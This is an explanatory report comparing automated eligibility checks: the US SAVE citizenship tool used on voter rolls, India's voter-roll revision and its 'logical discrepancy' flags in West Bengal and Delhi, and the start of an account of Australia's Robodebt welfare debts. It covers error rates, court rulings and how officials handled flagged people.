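SAVE flags very few of the voters it checks. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026), a FactCheck.org article, reported about 10,000 potential noncitizens among some 49 million registrations. The Department of Justice later reported 28,635 potential noncitizens and more than 65 million voters whom SAVE had confirmed as citizens.

| Check | Voters checked | Potential noncitizens | Per 100,000 voters |
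|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly two dozen states, by early 2026 | about 49 million | about 10,000 | 20 |
| 26 states, by mid-2026 | more than 65 million | 28,635 | 44 |
| Texas, October 2025 | about 18 million | 2,724 | 15 |

The rate in the later national count is about twice the rate in the earlier one. The two counts may define a potential noncitizen differently, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the later checks found more noncitizens.

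These counts include everyone SAVE flagged, and some of those people are citizens. The most careful estimate of how many comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center, the Washington think tank where Friedman and Orey work. It obtained detailed data from four jurisdictions. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that 22% of the people SAVE flagged there turned out to be citizens. The flag's precision was therefore at most 78%. It could be lower, because a citizen who never answers the election office's letter may look the same in the data as a noncitizen.

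The 22% is the share of SAVE's flags that were wrong. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) incorrectly describes it as at least one in five American voters. If SAVE had wrongly flagged one in five of the voters it checked, it would have flagged about 13 million citizens by mid-2026.

If the think tank's error share held for all 28,635 flags, about 6,300 citizens would have been wrongly flagged, or roughly one for every 10,000 voters checked. This is only an illustration, since four jurisdictions cannot represent 26 states. The risk is also much higher for some voters than for others. If naturalised citizens were a tenth of the voters checked and received nearly all the wrong flags, about one in 1,000 of them would be wrongly flagged.

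Local results vary widely. In Travis County, Texas, an investigation found that 25% of the people SAVE flagged as noncitizens had already proved their citizenship. In Boone County, Missouri, more than half of the 74 voters SAVE flagged were citizens, according to a ProPublica story published by The Texas Tribune.

The share of SAVE's flags that are correct would vary somewhat between states even if the tool worked equally well everywhere, because it depends on the proportion of noncitizens on the roll. Utah audited more than 2 million voter records in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens. If SAVE wrongly flagged one voter in 10,000 on a roll of that size, it would flag about 200 citizens. Even if it also caught all 52 people Utah found, only about 21% of its flags would be correct. In a state with few noncitizens on its roll, the share of wrong flags is therefore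 likely to be higher than the national figures suggest.

Supporters of SAVE often cite a much better number, the official accuracy rate of 98%, down from 99%. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, a group that wants stricter immigration enforcement, told The Washington Times (2026) that this was "pretty good" for a government program. But the rate covers only the checks that analysts make by hand. It cannot apply to the automated checks of voters, since wrongly flagging 2% of 65 million people would produce 1.3 million wrong flags. Manual checks may well be accurate, but the hypothetical woman's trouble began when her query stopped before an analyst saw it.

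Jenks also compares SAVE with E-Verify, which employers use to check whether new staff may work. E-Verify had early problems, but the government now reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 applicants, which is a fair argument that such systems can improve. However, that figure can't be compared directly with the Bipartisan Policy Center's 22%, because it is a share of everyone checked rather than of those flagged. As a share of everyone checked, SAVE's errors already appear to be lower than E-Verify's.

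### How many noncitizens there are to find

People also cite the flags when they argue about how many noncitizens are on the rolls. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, believes there are "at least tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands". The total would be about 70,000 if the rest of the country's roughly 200 million registrations resembled those in the 26 states and every flagged person outside the 22% were a noncitizen. That fits Lee's lower figure but not his higher one. The estimate is rough, because the states that use SAVE are not a random selection. It also counts registered people, many of whom may never have voted.

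The Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election* (2026) tried to count noncitizens' votes instead. The brief, which President Trump has promoted, linked voting records to files from other federal agencies. It classified more than 128 million votes as cast by citizens and more than 24,000 as cast by noncitizens, and left over 32 million unanalysed. By this count, noncitizens cast about one in 5,300 of the classified votes.

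Former Census Bureau employees question the result in OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026). Misty Heggeness, an economist whose work the brief cites, says its lack of a named author is uncommon at the bureau. Amy O'Hara, who once led the bureau's work on administrative records, warns that mismatches between voter files and citizenship records could inflate the count, and notes that the brief gives no measure of variance.

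This objection is serious because the brief found noncitizen votes among such a small share of voters. If the linkage wrongly matched just one voter in 5,300 to a noncitizen's record, those errors could account for every noncitizen vote in the brief. The bureau says it used only links with a high probability of being correct, but without an error rate, readers cannot tell whether the links were accurate enough.

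The brief attributes 2,500 of these votes to Texas, close to the state's 2,724 SAVE flags. The similarity only weakly supports either number, because the first counts votes from 2020 and the second counts registrations in 2025. Both also draw on Social Security and immigration records, so an outdated entry could affect both.

### What Missouri, Texas and Utah did with the results

Homeland Security's agreement with election offices requires them to seek additional verification for any voter whom SAVE does not confirm as a citizen. Before removing anyone, they must also provide notice and a hearing, or whatever other process state law provides. States have applied these terms very differently.

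Missouri officials told county clerks to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting while the clerks checked their citizenship. Hundreds of those voters turned out to be citizens. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received her list of 74 names in November 2025. She pulled the voters' registration forms, and the second one had the initials of one of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalisation ceremony.

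Lennon's discovery shows that a local office may have information that a federal database lacks. A form the county already had was enough to clear this voter. Missouri's order imposed the penalty before that check, so a citizen could have been unable to vote if an election had been held in the meantime.

Texas sent notices to flagged voters, who had 30 days to provide proof of citizenship or lose their registration. By contrast, the 1993 Act lets voters suspected of having moved keep voting through two federal general elections. The League of Women Voters, a civic group that sued over SAVE, found four members in Texas who had naturalised but whose Social Security records were out of date. Two sent their documents and stayed on the roll, while the state cancelled the registrations of the other two. One of them learned of the cancellation only later and had to make several phone calls to find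 out why it had happened and how to correct it.

Texas argued in court that it never cancels a registration solely because of a SAVE response, since it first seeks additional verification. For these voters, that verification was a letter asking them to prove their citizenship. If they did not reply in time, the state treated the flag as correct. A quarter of those flagged in Travis County had already given proof, and a search for it would have spared them from having to reply.

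A wrong flag in Texas could also lead to an investigation. The secretary of state's office said that if people "deemed non-citizens" had voted, it would refer them to the state's attorney general for investigation.

Texas announced 2,724 potential noncitizens before its counties had investigated them. Utah published its results at a later stage of its review, and its May 2026 report separated the 27 people it had found to be noncitizens from the 25 it considered likely to be, so readers could see how much doubt remained. The small total also suggests why individual checks are feasible for a state, though Utah's voter roll is much smaller than Texas's.

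The Bipartisan Policy Center considers SAVE valuable as an initial screen, but in a report quoted by Nissenbaum it writes that SAVE "performs poorly" as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship. The workload supports using SAVE as a screen. At fifteen minutes a case, checking all 28,635 flags against existing files would occupy about four clerks in total for a year across 26 states. Cases that need letters, replies and documents would take longer, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the work of examining 65 million registrations.

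### The government's case

The Department of Justice defends the new SAVE as an improvement on the old version, which could not confirm the citizenship of most Americans. The new version has confirmed the citizenship of tens of millions, so states have fewer voters to question. The government calls it counterintuitive that a verification system "can injure someone by working better", and no court has found that the 2025 changes made SAVE less accurate.

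This is persuasive for any single query but less so for the system as a whole, because election offices hardly used the old SAVE. It could therefore prompt few letters to citizens, however poor its answers were. The new version gives better answers but checks far more people, so the number of citizens who have to prove their status can rise.

The department also argues that any harm comes from the states. SAVE changes nobody's registration, and a state can ask its voters for proof of citizenship without using SAVE. But under Homeland Security's own agreement, states are to contact every voter for whom SAVE returns anything other than US citizen, so letters to wrongly flagged citizens are part of the system's design. A state that suspends voters before writing to them, as Missouri did, does so by its own choice.

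SAVE flagged at least 38 citizens in Boone County alone. The government argues that harm is rare because the plaintiffs identified only four affected voters, all in Texas, after nearly 60 million requests. But those four are members of the organisations that sued, so the count is a poor measure of how many other citizens SAVE flagged.

A further argument, which civil-rights groups might accept, is that a reliable background check could spare most voters from having to produce documents. The Institute for Responsive Government observed in 2025 that the lack of any federal system covering all citizens had encouraged proposals for such a requirement. The minority whose records are out of date, mainly naturalised citizens, would still have to prove their citizenship.

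SAVE also has uses outside elections, which the government wants to protect. Federal agencies have submitted more than 298 million requests, mostly with Social Security numbers and bulk uploads, as part of an effort to keep benefits from ineligible immigrants. States must use the updated system before they issue commercial driving licences. Errors in these uses would affect a person's income or job, but the evaluations of voter checks do not measure those errors.

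### The courts and the sharing of records

The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend the new SAVE that November because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. By the following year, states had run their rolls through the system, and the League could identify members who had lost their registrations. On 22 June 2026, the judge ruled for the plaintiffs and set aside the 2025 changes.

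Her reasons mainly concerned how the agencies shared data. She held that the Social Security Act made the records confidential, and that the Privacy Act of 1974 allowed agencies to share them only for purposes compatible with the original purpose of collecting them. People had given their details to get a Social Security number, a purpose she considered unrelated to checking voter rolls.

She also found that the government had skipped a step required by the Privacy Act, which obliges an agency to publish a new use of its records at least 30 days in advance and invite comments. Homeland Security launched the new SAVE on 22 May 2025 and published its notice on 31 October, with immediate effect. The judge thought the missed step mattered because public comments might have alerted the agencies to people who had never updated their Social Security records, having no reason to expect anyone to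 use those records this way.

The plaintiffs also claimed that the data were too inaccurate to meet the Privacy Act's standards. Sooknanan described the citizenship data as unreliable but did not rule on that claim, because she had already found other grounds to decide the case. The litigation has therefore not settled how accurate a citizenship check must be before a state may use it on its voters.

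The government disabled the new features, but a second court ordered it to restore some of them. Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio had settled their earlier lawsuit in return for a promise that SAVE would accept Social Security numbers and bulk uploads, and on 7 July a federal judge in Florida enforced that settlement. For the rest of the summer, those four states could use features that were unavailable to other states.

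On 4 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 not to suspend Sooknanan's order. The Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September. The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*.

The Supreme Court majority in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) based its reasoning on a 1996 immigration law under which, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, no official or agency may restrict the exchange of citizenship information with the immigration authorities. The law also requires those authorities to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship. The majority concluded that the law probably overrides the confidentiality rules Sooknanan had relied on.

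Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She read the 1996 law as a limit on what officials and agencies may do, and argued that when Congress itself makes records confidential, no official is restricting anything. The majority called the distinction "illusory", because a law can block an exchange only if someone invokes it.

The Court accepted that the errors affect people. One League member in Louisiana had naturalised, but her Social Security record did not show it. The majority thought SAVE would probably have led the state to ask her for more proof of citizenship, and that this was enough of an injury for the League to sue. It still sided with the government because it expected the League to lose on the law.

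The ruling came 39 days before the midterm elections of 3 November. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the administration's search had not led to large purges, and that election experts expected the ruling to have little immediate effect. One reason is that the 1993 Act bans systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election. Courts disagree about whether the ban protects people who were never eligible to register. Two federal appeals courts have applied it to suspected noncitizens and one has not, and the Supreme Court has taken up the question in *RNC v. Mi Familia Vota*.

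The September order lets states use the new SAVE only while the appeal continues, so the midterms passed without a final ruling on whether the system is legal. If the government wins, the remaining limits on how states treat voters flagged by SAVE will come mostly from state law, the 1993 Act and the agreements that election offices sign.

### Federal demands for whole voter rolls

Under those agreements, a state chooses which voters to check and receives the results. The federal government is also suing most states for complete copies of their voter rolls, according to *What Is the SAVE System?*, a guide by Campaign Legal Center, which opposes the administration in several of these cases. The executive order of March 2025 had already required Homeland Security to compare voter records with federal immigration databases.

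States have resisted handing over their voter rolls, partly on privacy grounds. In January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the Justice Department's suit to obtain that state's roll. Sooknanan quoted his opinion several times in her own, including a passage on Congress's wish to prevent national data banks on citizens.

The administration argues for collecting the rolls much as it argues for SAVE, saying that federal agencies hold the best citizenship records and some states will not use them. A central search could reach voters in those states. But federal officials would have less ready access to the registration forms and earlier proofs of citizenship that cleared people in Boone and Travis counties. They would have the same outdated Social Security codes and would still need a local office to find out which flags were wrong.

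## India's voter-roll revision and its "logical discrepancy" flags

The American citizenship check flagged about 44 of every 100,000 voters it looked up. In December 2025, software run by the Election Commission of India flagged about 17,000 of every 100,000 voters in West Bengal, a state bordering Bangladesh with more than 76 million voters. The software compared what voters had written about their parents and grandparents with voter lists more than twenty years old, and did not search citizenship records. It flagged people whose family details did not seem to fit, and the Commission called these cases "logical discrepancies".

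The flags were part of the Special Intensive Revision, a re-registration of India's voters that the Election Commission, a constitutional body with three members, announced in June 2025. The Commission started in Bihar, moved on to twelve more states and territories that autumn, and later extended the revision to the rest of the country. ISAS (2025), a research institute in Singapore, quotes the formal aim as a roll on which "no eligible citizen is left out" and no ineligible person is included.

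The rolls did need correcting. By September 2026 the revision had removed about 130 million names, of which the Commission classed 27 million as dead and 10 million as duplicates. It recorded most of the others, about 95 million, as absent, moved or otherwise unaccounted for, and those classifications are much harder to verify than a death.

### From presumed eligible to proving a link

Indian officials used to presume that a person on the roll belonged there. In 1983 the Commission required anyone who wanted a name deleted to supply documentary proof. In the revision of 2002 and 2003, officials could not test the citizenship of a listed voter unless somebody objected, and the objector had the burden of proof. Assam was an exception. In 1997 officials there doubted the citizenship of about 300,000 people and marked them as "D-voters", and many had to defend their status before special tribunals.

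The new revision reversed the presumption by requiring every voter to return a form to be included on the draft roll. Voters in Bihar had from 1 July to 25 July 2025 to do so. People who were not on Bihar's 2003 roll also had to submit documents proving their citizenship and, depending on their year of birth, documents for one or both parents. Many Indians, particularly poor people and women, do not have these documents.

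For the next twelve states the Commission introduced "mapping", under which voters who could trace themselves or a relative to the roll of 2002–2004 no longer needed documents. Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar said in October 2025 that "the burden of proof was shifting from the citizens to the database", according to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative newsroom. This was a relief for people who could be matched to the database. But nobody wrote down which relatives counted. Kumar told journalists that an uncle would count, while The Reporters' Collective found field officers accepting only parents and grandparents.

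A common identity number would have made some of this work easier, and the Commission had tried to use Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number that the government issues to residents and ties to their fingerprints and iris scans. In 2015 the Commission began linking voter cards to Aadhaar so that it could find duplicates by looking for cards with the same number. It stopped that August after the Supreme Court restricted the use of Aadhaar. It later said, in answer to an information request, that it had deleted no voter cards because they were not linked to Aadhaar. Aadhaar could not have shown whether a voter was a citizen, because foreigners who live in India can also have a number.

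### The de-duplication software

The Commission also had software for finding people registered twice. The Reporters' Collective describes a tool from 2018 that uses machine learning to look for entries with similar names, relatives' names, addresses and ages, and can compare the photographs on voter cards. The Commission's 2023 manual told officials to run it on the entire roll before the 2024 national election. After a match, officials had to check on the ground, notify the voter and allow 15 days for a reply before they could delete an entry.

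The Commission did not use the tool in Bihar, where it had to re-register 78 million voters in about three months. Kumar explained in August 2025 that removing duplicates required visits and time for the voter to respond. The newsroom later searched Bihar's final roll and found more than 1.4 million suspect entries. One was a 19-year-old with two voter cards at the same address and identical details on both. The journalists confirmed only some of the suspect entries on the ground, so the number of real duplicates is unknown.

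In November 2025 the Commission told the Supreme Court that the software's results were "variable" and that large numbers of the suspected duplicates were not duplicates, but it gave no figures. The Reporters' Collective found that eight days later the Commission switched the software back on in the twelve states without following the manual's procedure. Officers received lists of suspected duplicates on their phones and used their own judgement to mark each entry "verified" or "uncollectable".

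The Commission in effect told the Court that the tool had low precision, but the manual used it only to flag entries for checking. The Commission dropped the tool in Bihar, and duplicates stayed on the roll. In the next twelve states, it used the tool but skipped most of the checking.

### How the mapping check worked

Booth-level officers, local staff each responsible for the voters of one polling booth, did the mapping by hand. They took the old roll from house to house and tried to find each voter or a relative on it. The voter's form recorded the link, and the officer typed the details into an app. Voters without a link were "unmapped" and would have to produce documents.

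The Commission then added software that tested the links the officers had already made. In Uttar Pradesh, lists of suspect voters reached officers' phones around 18 to 20 December, days before the draft roll was due. One officer in Ghaziabad told the newsroom that his team had finished the process and now had to start again.

The software needed the old rolls as data to compare them with the new forms, but the rolls were on paper, and in West Bengal most were in Bangla. Computers read the pages and converted the names into English letters. A senior official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the quality: "We don't know if the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60% accurate". On 29 December, in an internal letter that The Reporters' Collective obtained, the state's election office acknowledged "sporadic errors" in the conversion.

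Officers had linked roughly 68 million West Bengal voters to the old roll. If the computers misread the relevant name for 5% of them, the software could wrongly flag about 3.4 million people. If they misread it for 40%, the software could flag about 27 million.

The software flagged a voter if any of these conditions held:

- the relative's name on the form did not match the name on the old roll;
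- the age gap between the voter and a parent was too small or too large;
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older than the voter;
- more than six voters had linked themselves to the same ancestor;
- the voter's recorded gender did not fit the name.

Reports differ on the permitted age gap between parent and child. The newsroom gives it as 15 to 45 years in one article and 18 to 45 in another. The second article also gives a minimum gap of 50 years for grandparents. Other accounts give 15 to 50 years for parents. The Commission published no manual, so it is unclear whether the limits changed over time, differed between states or were misreported.

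An invented example shows how the rules work. Mitali Chatterjee is 38 and lives in Kolkata. She was 15 in 2002, too young to be on that year's roll, so she links herself to her father, Bimal, then 52. Her booth officer knows the family and finds Bimal's entry at once. On her form, Mitali writes his name as Bimal Chatterjee, as it appears on his passport. But the 2002 roll has his surname in Bangla, which the computer converts to Chattopadhyay. Chatterjee is the anglicised form of the same surname, but the software compares the spellings, finds a mismatch and flags Mitali.

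Her age causes no problem, because Bimal would be 75 in 2025, 37 years older than she is. Her brother Arjun is 27, 48 years younger than Bimal, so he receives a second flag if the limit is 45 but not if it is 50. If he had named his mother, who was 40 in 2002, the gap would have been 36 years, so his result depends on which parent he and the officer happened to choose. If Bimal had seven adult children who all named him, the software would flag all seven even if every record were perfect.

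The officer linked Mitali to the right man, so the failure came after the linkage. The rule used a difference in spelling as a proxy for a false family link, and a false family link as a proxy for being ineligible, but neither inference is strong. The rule is also poor at catching fraud, because an impostor who copied a stranger's name exactly from the old roll would pass the spelling check that Mitali would fail for writing the name her father uses.

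Krishnan recounts in *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* that Kalyan Banerjee, a lawyer and member of parliament, told the Supreme Court that his son's case was under review because of the surnames Banerjee and Bandopadhyay. The software flagged members of the Oraon community who spell their surname Xalxo, because it wrote the name as Khalkho. It also flagged voters who had shortened Mohammed to Md or Sheikh to Sk.

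Those last two abbreviations are common in Muslim names, and The Reporters' Collective found that notices for logical discrepancies were concentrated in the Muslim-majority border districts of Malda and Murshidabad. Few voters there had been unmapped in the earlier test for a link to the old roll. District counts cannot show whether the concentration came from rules that handle Muslim names and large families poorly or from a deliberate choice. Opposition parties allege that the revision was designed to help the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The party and Kumar deny this.

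### Flags, missing names and deletions

Indian sources count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), and several groups of West Bengal voters have similar totals, so the figures are easy to confuse.

| Date | What the figure counts | People in West Bengal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | Registered voters | about 76.6 million |
| 16 December 2025 | Names left off the draft roll | about 5.8 million |
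| 16 December 2025 | Unmapped voters | over 3.2 million |
| Mid-December 2025 | Voters flagged for logical discrepancies | 13.1 million |
| 2 January 2026 | Voters flagged for logical discrepancies | 9.5 million |
| Mid-January 2026 | Voters flagged for logical discrepancies | about 12.5 million |
| 24 January 2026 | Notices prepared for flagged and unmapped voters | over 15 million |
| April 2026 | Names removed since the revision began | about 9 million |
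| April 2026 | Registered voters at the state election | 68.4 million |

The number of flags fell and then rose again because the Commission kept changing the software. It first let local officials disregard minor errors, then added new filters. It published no account of how it had resolved the millions of cases that disappeared by 2 January. The highest total cited, 16.3 million, adds the 13.1 million flags of mid-December to the 3.2 million unmapped voters. Adding the unmapped voters to the January total of 12.5 million flags gives 15.7 million, which fits the number of notices.

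Officials left names off the draft roll mostly because they had recorded the voters as dead, moved or missing, and they used no spelling rule to do so. If 5.8 million of the 9 million removals happened at the draft stage, about 3.2 million came later. The roll shrank by only about 8.2 million because new voters joined it.

The Commission has never published the software's precision, but these figures give a rough upper limit. If all 3.2 million people removed later had been flagged by the software by mid-December, and all were ineligible, the flag would have been right for about 24% of the 13.1 million. Both assumptions raise the estimate, since some of those removed were unmapped voters and some were eligible. At least three-quarters of the people flagged therefore seem to have belonged on the roll.

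The software flagged even more people in Madhya Pradesh, 23.5 million, or 41% of the state's voters. The Reporters' Collective reports that the numbers surprised the Commission and that officials across states gave up trying to check everyone the software had first flagged. But in West Bengal, where the software had flagged a smaller share of voters, the Commission went on to summon flagged voters to hearings.

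### Signing thousands of notices a day

Under Indian law, the electoral registration officer in charge of a constituency's roll makes the decision on each voter. The Commission relied on this when it defended the notices before the Supreme Court. It said "There is no automated generation of notices", because officers signed each one "after application of mind", the Indian legal term for actually considering a case.

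Two of these officers gave The Reporters' Collective a different account. Each said that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day. At 4,000 notices in an eight-hour day, one person would have about seven seconds for each, and three or four people sharing the work would have less than half a minute. A senior state official said that officers had the software print all the notices for one part of a constituency at a time. He supposed that whether this counted as application of mind was "a question of degree".

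West Bengal could not properly check its 13.1 million flags in the few weeks it had. At fifteen minutes a case, the work would have taken about 1,900 clerks a year.

Local officers could have settled many cases without a hearing. One booth-level officer in Kolkata estimated that half the people summoned from his booth would not have needed to come had he been allowed to review the notices himself. This was a guess about a single booth, but other officers agreed that trivial mismatches far outnumbered serious ones. The Commission indicated through the press that booth officers were to resolve minor errors themselves, but the newsroom found that they were not doing so. One officer said he served a notice even where a single syllable differed, because "I will not risk it".

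The officers did not trust the software, so this was not automation bias, though it looks like it from outside. They had no written instructions on what evidence would clear a voter, and nobody would blame them for sending one notice too many. Training them to be more sceptical of the tool would have made little difference.

By 24 January, officials had delivered 9.5 million of the notices, and 3 million people had attended a hearing. Nearly 12 million hearings remained, and the final roll was due in three weeks. Each of the state's 294 constituencies would have had to hold almost 2,000 hearings a day to finish in time.

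Some people who did everything asked of them still had trouble. Sahidullah Munshi, a former judge of the Calcutta High Court, submitted his documents, including his passport, twice, without mentioning that he had been a judge. Officials marked him "not found" and restored him only after his case became public.

### ECINet and the officers who could not restore names

In Goa, officers had found 97 voters eligible, but the final roll left them out because ECINet, the Commission's central computer system for the rolls, had no "rollback facility" for putting a name back. The Indian Express revealed this on 23 September 2026, and *Goa case of 97 voters* (Singh, 2026) followed what happened next.

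The day after the story appeared, a booth officer brought Form 6, the application for new voters, to three brothers in the Taleigao constituency. By 1 October, 88 of the 97 were back on the roll. Of the other nine, three had Portuguese passports and six were abroad. Public attention got most of the problem fixed in about a week, which suggests that fixing it was never technically difficult.

Form 6 was an odd remedy, because applicants must declare that they have never been on a roll before, and a false declaration is a crime. A voter removed by mistake therefore had to sign something untrue to get back. Paresh Salgaonkar, who had filed a change of address and then found that his whole family was missing from the roll, refused to apply as a new voter and went to court. (Newspapers spell his surname both Salgaonkar and Salgaoncar, the kind of variation that the mapping software flagged.)

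On 5 November the Goa bench of the Bombay High Court ordered the Commission to restore him and five relatives to the electoral rolls. It also refused to suspend its order, Senjo M R (2026) reports in *HC orders ECI to restore Goa family's names to electoral rolls*. According to Daily Pioneer's *Bombay High Court Orders ECI to Restore Six Goa Voters*, the judges held that the Commission cannot require an existing voter who has moved to enrol as a new voter.

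The Indian Express investigation also revealed a dispute inside the Commission. Two of its three members, Sukhbir Singh Sandhu and Vivek Joshi, had formally objected at least 14 times in ten months to decisions they said were taken without their knowledge. Prabhasakshi's *Election Commission में अंदरूनी घमासान!* (2026), a Hindi news report, says they wrote in July to the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, about an order they thought removed an important layer of oversight from the Commission's IT division. They also called changes to Form 6 "illegal and unauthorized".

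In *Who controls your right to vote?*, Ashok Lavasa (2026), a former election commissioner, argues that the two objecting commissioners were right about the form. He points out that it belongs to rules that the Commission cannot amend without the government's approval, even if all three members agree. He also asks how the disputed orders came to be issued, since the law requires the Commission to decide unanimously or by majority and two of its three members objected.

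The Commission answered that nothing unusual had happened. *EC says reported internal objections were routine, rejects questions over its functioning* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes it as calling written notes and suggestions part of its "standard, ongoing practices". It also said the full Commission had unanimously approved the revision. Both accounts could be true if the members agreed on the revision as a whole and the objections concerned later orders, but only the Commission's records of those decisions could show this. The Commission has since set up a committee to review whether ECINet complies with the law, and promised field officers more flexibility in using it.

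### What the Supreme Court has decided

India's Supreme Court has supervised the revision since July 2025 without ruling on whether the flags are lawful. In its first order on Bihar, the court said the case concerned the right to vote and went to the root of a democratic republic (Supreme Court of India, 2025). It urged the Commission to consider accepting Aadhaar and existing voter cards as evidence, and in August it directed that people missing from the draft roll could use Aadhaar to challenge their omission.

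On 19 January 2026, the Court told the Commission to publicly display the names of West Bengal voters flagged for discrepancies and to let them send a representative with their documents. This helped people who had never received a notice, but it did not reduce the number of cases.

Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister, asked the Court to order that the April election use the previous year's roll. The judges declined to halt the revision, and on 9 February they said they would allow no impediments to it. The Court later assigned the disputed cases to judicial officers instead of election staff. These officers restored most of the disputed names, and the Commission published a supplementary roll two days before polling. About 2.2 million appeals against exclusion were still unheard when the state voted. The BJP won 208 of the 294 seats.

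On 27 May the Court upheld the revision in Bihar, accepted that the Commission may examine citizenship, and made recommendations on transparency and fair hearings. The Commission treated the judgment as approval of its methods more generally. In *Bihar to Bengal, the great Indian disenfranchisement*, Dasgupta (2026) argued that the exclusions had overturned the principle that a government's legitimacy rests on the will of the people.

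The Court rejected that reading when the revision reached Delhi. Roy reports in *Delhi SIR* that in September the Court criticised "mechanical" notices there and suggested that the Commission publish answers to common questions. On 28 October the Commission's lawyer argued that the judges had examined every step of the revision. Justice Joymalya Bagchi replied that Bihar's revision had not used the discrepancy category, so the Court had never ruled on it. He said the judges had allowed the category in West Bengal only "as an interim arrangement", as Roy reports in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*.

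Bagchi also asked how officials could reopen the entry of a man who was himself on the 2003 list, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T in *SC tells EC to find the 43 lakh missing Delhi voters*. He stressed that such observations were not conclusive. The question is still hard for the Commission to answer, because its own rules treat the old roll as sufficient proof.

In his column on the hearing, Krishnan asks what would follow if the Court eventually struck the category down. Such a ruling could protect voters in Delhi and in later revisions, but it would come too late to give people in West Bengal a vote in the April election, so for them the interim arrangement was effectively final.

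The Court has had a more immediate effect on the forms. In October it called the official forms "cast in stone" and asked the Commission to keep Form 8 open to people missing from Delhi's draft roll. Existing voters use that form for corrections and changes of address. After a further hearing in November, deleted voters could use Form 8 too, so they no longer have to declare that they have never been registered.

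### The Commission's defence and the argument from appeals

The Commission's lawyer told the Court in October that "deletion" was a "misnomer" for names missing from a draft roll, because anyone can ask to be included until the date for nominating candidates. In Delhi, the distinction affects about 4.8 million people, a third of the roughly 14.5 million voters the city had when the revision began there. They are missing from the draft roll because no form came back. Officials recorded 200,000 of them as dead, 3.2 million as permanently moved and 1.1 million as untraceable. Separately, the software flagged 1.9 million voters for logical discrepancies, and about 3.3 million others had no link to the old roll.

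Many of the 3.2 million have probably moved, so it would be wrong to call them all disenfranchised, and a roll that still listed those who moved would be inaccurate. But a missing form is weak evidence of a move, as Wisconsin discovered with its unanswered postcards, and the Commission's position leaves voters to correct mistakes. In October the judges told the Commission to take on this work by finding out where the missing people had gone, and Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court questions Election Commission on use of Form 6* (2026) reports that they urged it to approach voters itself.

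People can only correct a mistake they know about. In Bihar, the Commission argued that the law did not require it to give reasons for leaving someone off a draft roll if it had not received that person's form. Vincent, describing the Commission's affidavit, reports that the Commission also claimed to have given the names and reasons to the political parties, but the opposition parties denied this.

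Supporters of the revision argue that if millions of eligible people had lost their vote, far more of them would have appealed. Hindustan Times' *81% pleas before Bengal post-SIR tribunals seek cuts, not inclusion* (2026) reports figures that the Supreme Court heard in August about West Bengal's appeal tribunals. Only about 700,000 appeals came from voters challenging their own exclusion, while 81% of all cases were requests to remove somebody from the rolls. The argument has some force because the state's politics are fiercely competitive, and parties had a strong incentive to help their supporters file.

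The 700,000 appeals reported in August equal more than a fifth of the roughly 3.2 million people removed after the draft roll. They equal only about 8% of all 9 million removals, but most of those names were already missing from the draft, and many belonged to dead people, who could not appeal. The August figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2.2 million appeals against exclusion that were reportedly pending in April, unless the tribunals had dealt with most of them in between or the two counts define an appeal differently.

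The 81% is weak evidence about ordinary voters. It implies about 3 million cases seeking removals, and people who file in bulk can produce such a total quickly, as the private challengers in Georgia did. Lavasa draws issues from the two commissioners' objections, including 1.6 million appeals filed before these tribunals, allegedly against voters whom the judicial officers had restored.

In *The missing votes and the politics of electoral deletion*, Kapil Sibal (2026), a lawyer for people challenging the revision, writes that the tribunals have restored the overwhelming majority of the names whose removal voters contested. This is strong evidence that officials removed many eligible people. It does not show that most of those who never appealed were also eligible, because people with good documents are the most likely to appeal. A check of a random sample of the removed names would be far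 better evidence than either side's count, but nobody has published one.

Jain (2026), in *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals*, reports that a group of voters say they were removed from the rolls over logical discrepancies without a notice or a reasoned decision from the judicial officers. In August, the Supreme Court had prioritized appeals against exclusion with the 2029 elections in view. In October, these voters asked the court to decide their appeals sooner so that they could vote in the municipal elections in Kolkata and Howrah.

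## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed money for welfare benefits they had received years earlier. Many of them owed nothing. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used a much simpler rule than India's voter-roll software. It divided a person's annual income evenly among the fortnights of the year. The software did this calculation as its designers intended, but the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

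Most of the evidence comes from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony. Its head, Catherine Holmes, concluded in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

### How averaging creates a debt

People on income support report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, which reduces their payment if they earn more than a set amount in a fortnight. Employers separately report to the tax office what they paid each worker. They may give the exact dates the pay covers, but they only have to name the financial year.

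The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two sets of figures and told recipients to go online to explain any difference. If someone did not reply, failed to explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period. The software recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which this average was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit.

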